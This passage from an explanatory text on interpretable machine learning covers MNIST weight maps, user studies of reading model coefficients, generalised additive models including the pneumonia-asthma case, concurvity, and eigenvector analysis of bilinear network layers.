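The shapes in a weight map also depend on MNIST's centring of the digits. Suppose a classifier of 1s against 0s has weights of 0.5 down a central column of 20 pixels, −0.4 down the column three pixels to the right, and zero everywhere else, including the intercept. A thin vertical stroke through the central column has a logit of 10. If the stroke moves three pixels to the right, its logit becomes −8, and the classifier gives a probability of over 99.9% that it is a 0.

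Measurements of this effect are harder to find than statements of it. *Collaborative creativity with Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a softmax classifier with about 90% accuracy on MNIST and notes that it classifies shifted, rotated or resized digits poorly. This remark follows from the model's form and is not a test result.

*Linear Maximum Margin Classifier for Learning from Uncertain Data* (2015) tested linear classifiers on 1s and 7s shifted by random distances. Each classifier trained on only 25 images per digit, and the results are averages over 100 runs. The images also had added noise, so the results don't show how much the shifts alone reduced accuracy.

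The closest measurement is in LeCun and colleagues' list, where straightening slanted digits reduced a linear classifier's error. It shows that alignment matters, but it concerns slant and not position. Anyone with a trained classifier could measure the effect of position by moving the test images one pixel at a time and recording the error at each distance.

### How people read transparent models

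Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a linear model's coefficients helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices, and most participants had a model's help. Some participants saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only the predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two inputs or eight. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came mainly from the presentation.

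In the first two experiments, participants who saw a model with two coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely than participants who saw an eight-input model with hidden coefficients, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The coefficients also made it harder to catch one of the model's mistakes. The model overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because each bathroom added so much to its estimate. In the first two experiments, with 1,250 and 750 participants, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. In the third, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, with 800 participants, but not among those who were warned that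 the apartment was unusual.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. This is plausible, but the warning is weak evidence for it, because pointing out an oddity would help people no matter why they had missed it. A stronger sign of overload is that participants who saw all eight coefficients were worse at guessing the model's predictions than any other group, including those who saw none.

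One of the eight coefficients, for the total number of rooms, was negative because the number of rooms correlates with the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the negative sign may have looked like an error. A red cell in the middle of a blue stroke can puzzle a viewer of a weight map in the same way.

Coefficients can still help people find a model's faults. The researchers used the large bathroom coefficient to design apartments that the model would overprice. A weight map could similarly show where a stray mark would most distort the classifier's scores.

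A classifier's weights are harder to read than those of a house-price model because they involve log-odds. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, studied this with 36 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JP Morgan. Participants saw the weights of logistic models with two inputs, along with example values for both inputs and the resulting probability. They then said whether a change to one input would raise or lower the probability, and by roughly how much.

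Participants were much better at judging the direction of the change than its size. When asked about size, they most often answered "don't know", and wrong answers were the next most common. They did better with a simplified version of each model that replaces the logistic curve with three straight lines, so that a weight directly gives the change in probability over most of the range. The share of correct answers was 23 to 50 percentage points higher with the simplified version for size (a 95% confidence interval) and 3 to 16 points higher for direction.

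The participants were not told what kind of model they were looking at, so some who failed may have been able to convert log-odds but not known that they needed to. Many viewers of a weight map are in the same position, because the picture has nothing to show that its colours are in log-odds.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists read charts of additive models and of SHAP values. They planted problems in census data on income and watched 11 data scientists explore a model trained on it. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, which created a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem. Another saw the spike, could not explain it and concluded that it "makes sense". Only three noticed that two inputs contained the same information about education. This duplication spreads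 the importance of education over both inputs, much as two identical pixels can share a weight.

On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six kinds of problem, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Many also overlooked that the charts had different axis ranges, and so misjudged how much each input contributed. Viewers who compare digit maps with separate colour scales can make the same mistake.

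Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. No more than 5.6% accurately described the score axis for any type of chart. People who saw additive models read the charts more accurately than people who saw SHAP values, although the two groups saw different underlying models.

Some participants saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than other participants but were just as willing to deploy it. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

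None of these three studies tests digit weight maps. The difficulty with log-odds probably applies to them too, because a cell's colour represents the same quantity as a logistic coefficient. The effect of overload is harder to predict, because a map has about a hundred times as many weights as the eight-input price model, but a viewer can take in its overall shape at a glance. Even people who see the shape clearly may be bad at predicting what the classifier will do with a new image.

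### Turning an impression into evidence

Hiding the labels tests whether a map looks like its digit, because someone who knows that a map belongs to the 3 will look for a 3. If people who see the ten maps in random order can match them to the digits much more often than one time in ten, the resemblance is real. Redrawing the map with different colour limits shows whether the impression depends on the colour scale.

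Retraining with different random seeds shows which details of the map are stable. With an L2 penalty, the best weights don't depend on the starting values, so if the maps visibly differ, training probably stopped too early. Without a penalty, the seed can also change the weights on border pixels that are never inked and how weight is divided among similar pixels.

Retraining on new images is a stronger test, but a few runs are not enough. Suppose five classifiers train on five separate sets of images, and one cell's sign is a coin toss each time. The cell will still have the same sign in all five runs one time in 16. In a map made entirely of such cells, about 49 of the 784 would look stable. Agreement between runs also does not show that a pixel carries information about the digit, because a suppressor's weight can be stable too.

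To measure how much the classifier relies on a group of pixels, an analyst can set them to their average values in all the test images and count the new errors. Retraining without those pixels tests whether the classifier needs them, since other pixels may supply the same information. If the error rises sharply in the first test but barely rises after retraining, the original classifier relied on the pixels but didn't need them.

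To test suspicious border weights, the analyst should add ink rather than remove it, because most images have no ink there. In the nine-pixel example, a full-ink mark in a blank corner would change the decision for every image with a logit between −3 and 0. The analyst can count such images in a real test set to see whether the blue corner is a practical problem.

Comparing the map with the class-mean difference shows how much of the map could have come from averaging the images. Measuring the angle between the two pictures, as Tanay and Griffin did for their own classifiers, is more reliable than judging the resemblance by eye. When they and Goodfellow and colleagues judged the same weights by eye, they disagreed. The cells where the map and the class-mean difference have opposite signs deserve the closest attention. Their weights may be cancelling noise, sharing a signal with their neighbours,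 or fitting a few odd training images.

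## Additive models: reading a curve for each input

In a linear model, an input has the same effect per unit at every value. If a hospital predicted deaths from pneumonia with logistic regression, an extra year of age would add the same amount to the logit at 20 as at 80. Generalised additive models (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) remove this restriction by giving each input a smooth curve, called a shape function, instead of a weight. The model still sums the inputs' contributions, so a reader can study one curve at a time.

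To learn a curve, Hastie and Tibshirani fitted a short straight line to the data points nearest each value of the input and used the line's height at that value as the curve's height. The share of the points used for each line controls the smoothness. A tiny share makes the curve follow every random fluctuation, and the largest share produces the single straight line of a linear model. With several inputs, they adjusted the curves one at a time in repeated passes.

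### Learning the curves with small trees

The explainable boosting machine is a modern additive model that builds its curves from decision trees. Its developers' documentation, InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, describes it as "completely interpretable" and often as accurate as the best black-box models. Zhang and colleagues explain the training procedure in their paper on models with many classes, though it is easiest to follow with two.

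Every curve starts flat at zero. The program takes the first input, say age, and computes the error y − p for every patient, where y is 1 for a death and 0 for a survival. It then fits a tree to these errors using age alone. The tree has three leaves, so it cuts the ages into three ranges and gives each range one number. The program fits 100 such trees to random resamples of the patients, averages them, multiplies the average by a learning rate of 0.01 and adds the result to the age curve. Then it recomputes the errors and does the same for the next input. After the last input, it returns to the first. It runs for up to 5,000 rounds and stops early if the loss on held-out patients no longer improves.

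The tree's number for each range is the sum of the errors divided by the sum of p(1 − p). Suppose the model gives everyone a probability of 0.11, and 15% of the patients over 70 died. Their average error is 0.04 and p(1 − p) is 0.098, so the number for that range is 0.41. This is multiplied by 0.01, so the age curve rises by 0.004 above age 70. A training step can raise or lower any stretch of the curve, whereas in a linear classifier it multiplies the errors by the input and can only change the slope of a line. Thousands of these steps add up to a curve made of many short, flat segments.

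Updating inputs in rotation with small steps also makes correlated inputs share an effect. Suppose two identical inputs are updated in turn, and each update removes 1% of the remaining error. After many rounds, the input updated first has 50.3% of the effect and the other has 49.7%, much as they would under an L2 penalty. If the program always updated the most helpful input instead, it could choose the same one every time and leave the other's curve flat. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, another page of the documentation, notes that since February 2024 the default settings have included some of this greedy selection, along with smoothing, and that both may change the curves. Different versions of the software can therefore produce different curves from the same data.

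Neural additive models use a small neural network for each curve and train all the networks together. The networks in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) have 6,721 parameters each, so a model with one network for each of a digit's 784 pixels would have about 5.3 million. Nobody has to read those parameters, because each network has one input and one output, and its graph shows everything it does.

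### Height, slope and jumps

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained an early explainable boosting machine on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom died. The model had 46 inputs and was meant for deciding which patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home.

The height of a curve is the input's contribution to the logit. The table gives the height of the age curve at four ages and the resulting risk for a patient whose other contributions sum to zero, assuming an intercept that corresponds to a 10% risk.

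| Age | Height of the curve | Odds of dying multiplied by | Probability of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.27 | 0.76 | 7.8% |
| 70 | 0 | 1 | 10.0% |
| 82 | +0.20 | 1.22 | 11.9% |
| 86 | +0.35 | 1.42 | 13.6% |

The slope of a curve at a given point acts as the input's weight there. Between ages 70 and 82, the curve rises by 0.20, or about 0.017 per year, so in that range the model behaves like a linear model with a weight of 0.017 on age. Between 18 and 50 the curve is flat, so the weight is zero.

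The age curve has a small jump at 67 and another at about 86, so the model distinguishes between patients just below and just above each of these ages. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which can change people's activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor early. They suggest that the second may arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an artefact. Their error bars, which show how much the curve varied over 100 resamples of the data, are fairly narrow around 67 and wider from 86. The curve drops after age 100, which they attribute to overfitting because so few patients were that old.

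Some parts of a curve have no data behind them. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because the hospitals treated such rates as normal and entered them as 0, as they did for 91% of patients. The model's curve for heart rate is level across that range, which a reader could mistake for a finding that risk doesn't vary there. Caruana and colleagues recommend printing a histogram of the data with each curve, which would make such a gap obvious.

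### Where the zero line comes from

The data determine only the sum of the curves. Adding 2 to the age curve at every age and subtracting 2 from the asthma curve would change no prediction, but every age would then appear to raise the risk. To prevent this, programs centre each curve by subtracting its average height over the training data and adding that average to the intercept. Hastie and Tibshirani did this in 1986.

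A height of zero then means an average contribution among the training patients. Centring the same curve on a different group would move the zero line, but slopes, jumps and differences in height between two ages would stay the same.

Caruana and colleagues write that centring lets a user delete a curve without biasing the predictions. That is true for the average logit but only roughly for the average probability. Suppose the intercept is −2.2 and one curve adds 1 for half the patients and subtracts 1 for the rest. The predicted risks are 23.1% and 3.9%, which average 13.5%. Without the curve, everyone has a predicted risk of 10.0%. A user who deletes an influential curve should therefore readjust the intercept.

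### One importance number per curve

With 46 curves, or thousands, readers want to know which to look at first. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes two common ways to turn a centred curve into one number. The mean absolute deviation is the curve's average distance from zero over the training data, and the variance is the average squared distance. For a straight line, the variance is the square of the standardised weight.

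The two measures can rank inputs differently. Suppose curve A has a height of 0.1 for half the patients and −0.1 for the other half, while curve B has a height of 2 for 1% of patients and about −0.02 for the rest.

| | Mean absolute deviation | Variance | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Curve B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2 |

Squaring gives more weight to rare, large effects, so B ranks first by variance and A by mean absolute deviation. B multiplies the odds by 7.4 for the few patients at its peak. Caruana and colleagues list other measures, including the largest contribution to any patient and the loss of accuracy when the user removes the curve. They conclude that no single measure is best and sort by a combination.

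### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project in which researchers compared several methods of predicting deaths. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a separate program for learning if-then rules had produced one stating that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern in the data was real, because the hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned it too, and worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, so they chose logistic regression for the planned trial, although it was less accurate.

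Caruana and colleagues found the same effect in their additive model. They point out that a user can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. They suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier and more aggressive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had not recognised either pattern.

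This is good evidence for the value of readable models, since people found a dangerous pattern before any patient was exposed to it. It is weaker evidence for curves in particular, because asthma is a yes-or-no input. Its curve has only two values, and the logistic regression showed the same effect as a negative weight. The curves for age and heart rate show details that a single weight could not.

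The asthma pattern also attracted attention because it contradicted medical knowledge. A misleading pattern that matches expectations is harder to catch. Readers can explain away even a strange one, as some of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study did. Retirement is a plausible explanation for the jump at 67, but nobody has tested it.

Repairing the model is harder than finding the fault. The records contain little information about how asthma patients would do without intensive care, so a doctor has to set the curve's new height. If the analyst deletes the asthma input and retrains, correlated inputs such as wheezing or chronic lung disease may take over part of its effect, in curves that look less suspicious.

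### Prediction and cause

The asthma curve correctly shows how likely patients with asthma were to die given the care they received, but the hospital needed to know how likely they would be to die if it sent them home. A curve learned from past records shows that risk only if the patients' treatment did not depend on the input, or if the other inputs account for that treatment.

Caruana and colleagues also describe a larger model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. One patient had a predicted probability of about 93%, and the six largest contributions all came from drugs, including treatments for cancer and for the nausea that chemotherapy causes. The large doses probably indicate a cancer that isn't responding to treatment, so the curves aren't evidence that withholding the drugs would keep the patient out of hospital. The model has no input that separates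 the effect of a drug from the reason for prescribing it.

They also write that these six terms triple the odds, but the contributions add up to 1.54 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.7.

Like weights, the curves depend on which other inputs are in the model, as Caruana and colleagues warn. The jumps in the age curve could come from overfitting, another input, something nobody measured, or a real change at that age, and we can't tell which from the curve alone.

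### Different curves with the same sum

Correlated inputs make weights ambiguous, and curves allow more kinds of overlap. Concurvity is the case in which a sum of functions of other inputs can imitate one input's shape function. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, give an example with two inputs. The first, x₁, is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, and the second, x₂, is its absolute value. They are uncorrelated, so a linear model would have no trouble separating them. But a V-shaped curve for x₁ produces exactly the same values as a straight line for x₂. If the quantity to predict is x₂, then

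c|x₁| + (1 − c)x₂

is a perfect prediction for every value of c. With c = 0 the first input has no effect. With c = 3, its curve is a steep V and the curve for x₂ slopes downwards, although the outcome equals x₂.

Zhang, Martinelli and John show how little accuracy helps to choose between such models. They trained neural additive models on artificial data with seven inputs, in which the outcome is

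y = 2x₁² + x₅³ + 2 sin(x₆) + noise.

Only inputs 1, 5 and 6 appear in the formula. But x₅ is x₃² plus a little noise, so x₃⁶ is almost the same as x₅³.

| Inputs in the model | Test error | Spread between five runs |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| 1, 5 and 6 | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0.539 | 0.009 |

The noise in y has a standard deviation of 0.5, so no model could have an expected error below 0.5, and all three come close. The last two differ by 0.011, which is about the spread between runs. In principle, swapping x₅ for x₃ loses only the small noise in x₅, which would raise the best possible error from 0.5 to about 0.5025.

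The plotted curves differ much more than the errors do. One model has a curve for x₅ that steepens gradually, and the other has a curve for x₃ that should stay nearly flat over the lower half of its range and then climb sharply. An analyst without the formula could not tell from the errors which input affects the outcome directly.

### Penalising curves that move together

Siems and colleagues propose a penalty to make the choice less arbitrary. For every pair of inputs, they compute the correlation between the heights of the two curves across the training data. They average the absolute values of these correlations, multiply the average by a chosen strength λ, and add the result to the loss. Training then favors curves that predict well without moving together.

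In the example with x₁ and its absolute value, the correlation between the two curves' heights fell from 0.92 to −0.03, with little loss of accuracy. When the two inputs were identical, the penalty made the model rely on one of them, and which one depended on the random starting values. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and only one affected the outcome, the model usually relied on that one.

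The penalty can also remove real effects. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The true curves are two straight lines whose heights also have a correlation of 0.9, so the true model is penalized. A model that drops x₂ and gives x₁ a slope of 1.9 avoids the penalty and still explains 95% of the variance in y. An analyst who saw only that model would conclude that x₂ doesn't matter.

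Zhang, Martinelli and John raise a different objection, that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. Their example uses two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and the function

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂.

As they increased λ, the correlation between the learned curves fell, but the heights remained related in a non-linear way, so it was still hard to say what each input contributed by itself. The result from Siems and colleagues shows the same kind of relation: the height of the penalised curve for x₂ was roughly the absolute value of the height of the curve for x₁.

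No sum of single-input curves can reproduce the term min(x₁, x₂), so the model would have been wrong at any λ, and the counterexample does not completely isolate the effect of the penalty. It still shows that a low correlation is poor evidence that the curves are easy to interpret. Zhang, Martinelli and John recommend giving experts several accurate models instead of one.

### How the fitting method changes the curves

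The shape of a curve depends on the method that fits it, even when the inputs and data are the same. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared additive models on ten datasets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Four methods had average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%, but their curves often differed.

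One dataset describes 6,172 defendants in Florida and records whether they reoffended. A model made of smooth curves (AUC 74.3%) showed a strong effect of race. A greedy version of the explainable boosting machine (AUC 74.5%), which always updates the most useful input, showed almost none. Other inputs that correlate with race may account for the effect in the second model, so its flat curve doesn't prove that it ignores race.

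Chang and colleagues also argue that greedy models predict less accurately for small groups. The greedy version's loss was 0.5% higher than the ordinary version's overall and 6% higher for Asian defendants. But there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the greedy version did better for the 11 Native Americans. The income data are somewhat stronger evidence. There, the greedy version's loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for 271 people in the smallest racial category.

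Smooth curves can miss sharp changes in risk, as an example from intensive care records shows. One input measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Staff often skipped this test for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average value, 332. The explainable boosting machine's risk curve drops sharply at exactly 332, which reveals the artificial entries. The smooth curve could not follow the drop and was distorted between 300 and 600, so it underestimated the risk of real patients in that range.

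Tree-based curves can err in the opposite direction. For blood pressure, they showed dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute these dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. They then replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth curve and retrained the models. The tree-based curves still jumped at 225 and dropped at 175. Treatment thresholds cannot explain those features in the artificial data, so similar features in the real data are weaker evidence of a treatment effect than they first appear. The same caution applies to the jumps in the pneumonia age curve, which also came from trees.

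Overall, Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models. Fitting both a smooth and a tree-based model is a sensible check. A pattern that appears in both models' curves is less likely to come from the method, while a sharp step that appears only in the trees' curve needs further investigation, for example into how people recorded the data.

### Two pixels that have to agree

Some patterns lie beyond every additive model, whichever method fits it. Suppose an image belongs to class A if two pixels agree, so that both have ink or both are blank, and to class B if they differ. All four combinations are equally common. For any intercept b and any two curves f₁ and f₂,

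z(0, 0) + z(1, 1) = 2b + f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1) = z(0, 1) + z(1, 0).

A correct classifier would give positive logits to the two images on the left and negative logits to the two on the right, making the sums unequal. The curves can therefore classify at most three of the four images correctly. The loss is lowest when both curves are flat and every image has a probability of 0.5, so a flat curve doesn't show that an input is uninformative.

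A pairwise term solves this. It is a function of two inputs that a reader can inspect as a heat map. Here it could add 2 to the logit when the pixels agree and subtract 2 when they differ, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.88. Enouen and Liu call such an effect synergy, as opposed to redundancy, where inputs carry overlapping information. They suggest training an additive model to check whether one number per input can explain a black box fairly. If the additive model is much less accurate than the black box, the explanation probably leaves out important combinations of inputs. They report a large accuracy gap for recognising birds in photographs.

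Pairwise terms make the single curves harder to read. In the pneumonia model, the age curve rises with age, but the heat map for age and cancer shows high risk for the youngest cancer patients and lower risk for older ones. To find the effect of age for a patient with cancer, a reader has to add together the age curve, this map, and every other map that includes age. The model uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs. Adding these pairs raised the AUC slightly, from 0.854 to 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

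Effects can also move between curves and maps. The model for the two pixels has a logit that can be written as

8x₁x₂ − 4x₁ − 4x₂ + 2.

If the map contains only the first term, it shows a large effect when both pixels have ink, and each single curve slopes steeply downwards. Both curves are flat if the map contains the whole expression instead, but the predictions are the same. Centring the map as a whole doesn't remove this ambiguity, because a user can still move a slope into the curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John describe a stricter rule in which the map must average to zero over each input separately. When all combinations of the two pixels' values are equally common, this rule selects the version with flat curves.

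### Why curves add little on digits

A curve needs a range of input values to be useful, and most MNIST pixels are close to blank or full ink. If a pixel took only the values 0 and 1, any curve would reduce to two heights:

f(x) = f(0) + (f(1) − f(0))x.

If every pixel were either blank (0) or full ink (1), each curve could be replaced by a straight line with weight f(1) − f(0), and the additive model would be identical to logistic regression. The two models can differ only because pixels at the edges of strokes are grey. A light grey might mean that a stroke passes beside the pixel, and full ink that it passes through. A curve could then rise for grey and fall for black, which a single weight can't do.

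Kishimoto and colleagues tested additive models on two related image tasks. On Fashion-MNIST, whose clothing pictures contain more shades of grey, logistic regression classified 84.7% of test images correctly. Four types of additive model with a curve for every pixel reached 86.2% to 86.7%. Adding pairs of pixels helped more. A model that selected 500 curves and 500 pairs during training reached 89.5%, compared with 91.0% for an ordinary neural network.

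The second task, Gisette, is to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. Logistic regression was right 97.9% of the time and the best model with single-input curves 97.4%, a difference of about six of the 1,400 test images. Gisette has 5,000 inputs, so it is not a direct test on the 784 pixels of MNIST. The result fits the expectation that curves help little on digits, and their extra flexibility may have caused some overfitting.

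The curves would also be harder to display than weights. A ten-digit classifier with a separate curve for each class and pixel would have 7,840 graphs in place of ten maps. One could colour each pixel by f(1) − f(0), the change from blank to full ink, but that map would omit the greys, where the curves differ from straight lines. Terms for pairs of pixels would be even more numerous, because 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs. Kishimoto and colleagues could not train models with all pairs on data with more than about 100 inputs, so they selected some of the pairs during training.

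### How hard it is to compute an explanation

A single curve is easy to read, but some questions about a decision involve all the curves at once. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied how the computing time for such questions grows with the size of the model. One example is finding the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take.

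To find such a set, the program holds inputs fixed, starting with those that could lower the logit most, until the rest cannot change the decision. Suppose a patient's logit is 3, so the model classifies the patient as high risk. Changing the first input in the worst way could lower the logit by 5, the second by 2 and the third by 0.5. Holding the first input fixed is enough, because the other two can lower the logit by only 2.5 together.

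The hard part is finding the lowest point of each curve. If an input has few possible values, the program can try them all. For smooth curves made of cubic pieces, it can use calculus. But when the curves are neural networks with continuous inputs, Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem is intractable in the worst case, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. Restricting each input to a limited number of values makes the problem tractable. A pixel has only 256 grey levels, so trying every value on all 784 curves would take about 200,000 evaluations.

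Bassan and colleagues list boosted trees as equally hard. That is puzzling for the usual explainable boosting machine, whose trees each compare one input with cut-off points. Its curves are constant between cut-offs, so a program can quickly list the cut-offs and check one value in each interval.

It is still hard to tell whether a given input can ever change a decision, even when each input has only a few values. An input whose curve has heights of only −0.1 and 0.1 can change the decision if some combination of the other inputs brings the rest of the logit within 0.1 of zero, and there may be too many combinations to check. Shapley values for the final yes-or-no decision are also intractable in general, although rounding the model's numbers coarsely can make them feasible. If the inputs are independent, the reader can get the logit's Shapley values directly from the graphs of the centred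 curves.

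## From pixel weights to networks with hidden layers

A neural network with a hidden layer starts like a linear classifier, with weighted sums of the pixels. Each sum belongs to a hidden unit. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

h = max(0, a + u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u₇₈₄x₇₈₄).

The network then combines the units' outputs using a second set of weights. With two classes, the logit is

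z = b + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + ….

A unit has 784 first-layer weights, so you can draw them as a map. Ink on a positive cell pushes the unit towards being active, meaning an output above zero. The digit an active unit favours depends on its second-layer weight, v.

Suppose a classifier of 3s against 8s has two hidden units, A and B, with second-layer weights of −2 and +3. One pixel has a first-layer weight of 1 for A and 0.5 for B. As long as no unit switches on or off, more ink at that pixel has these effects:

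| Active units | Change in the logit for a 3, per unit of ink |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 × (−2) + 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 |
| A only | −2 |
| B only | +1.5 |
| Neither | 0 |

The pixel is blue in both units' maps, yet ink there favours an 8 on some images and a 3 on others.

The strength of the colour is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU unit's first-layer weights and intercept by 10 and dividing its second-layer weight by 10 leaves every prediction the same but gives the unit's map ten times the contrast.

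### Pictures of hidden units

scikit-learn's pictures of hidden-unit weights, the ones with the clipped grey scale, come from a network with 40 units. It trained on 21,000 MNIST images for only eight passes and classified 95.3% of the other 49,000 correctly, compared with about 92% for the linear classifiers. The figure shows 16 of the 40 units and none of the 400 second-layer weights that connect the units to the ten digits. A viewer who sees an arc in one of the pictures can't tell whether the network treats it as evidence for a 3, evidence against a 3, or neither.

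According to the scikit-learn page, weights that look unstructured may belong to units that the network did not use. This is plausible because a ReLU unit that is inactive on every training image gets no gradient and largely keeps its random starting weights. But according to the same page, longer training would make the pictures of the weights much smoother, so a noisy picture may only mean that training stopped early. Counting the training images that activate the unit would help distinguish these two explanations.

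Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, consider weight pictures sensible for linear models but not very informative for most networks. They mention AlexNet, a network for photographs, as an exception. Its 96 first-layer filters each cover 11 by 11 pixels in red, green and blue, so they can be drawn as small colour pictures. In deeper layers the inputs are other units' outputs, which have no colours. Some researchers therefore add images that show what the connected units respond to. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that those images can be hard to interpret too.

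### Linear for one image at a time

The linear reading is still exact as long as the same units stay active, because a ReLU network is then a linear model with an intercept. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes such networks as dividing the possible inputs into regions and applying one linear formula in each. Each row of the table above is one region. The gradient map of an image is the weight map for its region, and it gives the exact effect of any change that doesn't switch a unit on or off.

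With 40 units there could be up to 2⁴⁰ regions, or about a trillion, so a pixel has no single weight that applies to every image. Contributions measured from a baseline are also no longer guaranteed to sum to the difference in logits between the image and the baseline. The terms w(x − r) sum to this difference if both lie in the same region, but a handwritten 3 and a blank page will usually activate different units.

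### A layer that multiplies two sums

Another approach is to change the network so that its weights are easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study bilinear layers, in which each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. With two pixels, a unit's output is

(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)(t₁x₁ + t₂x₂) = u₁t₁x₁² + (u₁t₂ + u₂t₁)x₁x₂ + u₂t₂x₂².

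A class's logit is a weighted sum of such units, so it is also a weighted sum over pairs of pixels, including each pixel paired with itself. The pair weights for one class form a 784-by-784 matrix. Because x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, only the sum of a pair's two entries matters, so we can set each entry to half that sum, which makes the matrix symmetric. The symmetric matrix still has 307,720 separate pair weights per class, far too many to read.

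A symmetric matrix can always be rewritten in terms of its eigenvectors, which turns the logit into a sum of squares:

z = λ₁(m₁·x)² + λ₂(m₂·x)² + ….

Each eigenvector m contains one number per pixel, so it can be drawn as a map. The dot product m·x is the sum of the ink weighted by that map, and the eigenvalue λ sets the size and sign of the term.

For example, suppose a logit is 4x₁x₂, which is high only if both pixels have ink. The symmetric matrix has 2 in both off-diagonal cells and 0 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues of 2 and −2. The logit therefore equals (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)².

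| Pixels with ink | Term with positive eigenvalue | Term with negative eigenvalue | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both | +4 | 0 | +4 |

The overall sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, because m·x and −m·x have the same square. Unlike in a linear classifier, then, a map with blue and red swapped describes the same model. An image that matches either the blue cells or the red cells raises the class's logit if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. An image that matches both equally has no effect, because the two parts cancel before squaring.

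The sum of squares is exact, but reading an eigenvector map like a weight map is only an analogy. Adding a little ink at pixel i changes a term by 2λ(m·x)mᵢ per unit of ink. The sign of this change depends on m·x, which depends on the rest of the image, so ink on a blue cell can raise the logit for one image and lower it for another.

This network shares an ambiguity with softmax regression. Adding the same matrix to all ten classes changes no prediction, but it can change every eigenvector. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this for a two-class task, where they analyse the difference between the two outputs because only that difference affects the prediction, but for the ten digits they show the eigenvectors of single classes. Subtracting the matrix for 6 from the matrix for 5 would give a safer basis for saying how the network separates those two digits.

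### Strokes, prototypes and stray pixels

In the trained digit networks, the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue usually showed a stroke typical of its digit or something like a whole example of it. For the digit 5, the first two positive maps responded to the top bar at slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the lower part. The negative maps were harder to interpret but generally showed strokes that a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve at the top right. Pearce and colleagues describe a badly drawn 5 for which the positive terms were about equally strong for 5, 6 and 8. The network classified it correctly because the negative terms lowered the logit for 5 the least.

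Few eigenvectors matter much. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in a network that had 300, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. The top eigenvectors also stayed fairly stable when they retrained networks of the same size, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

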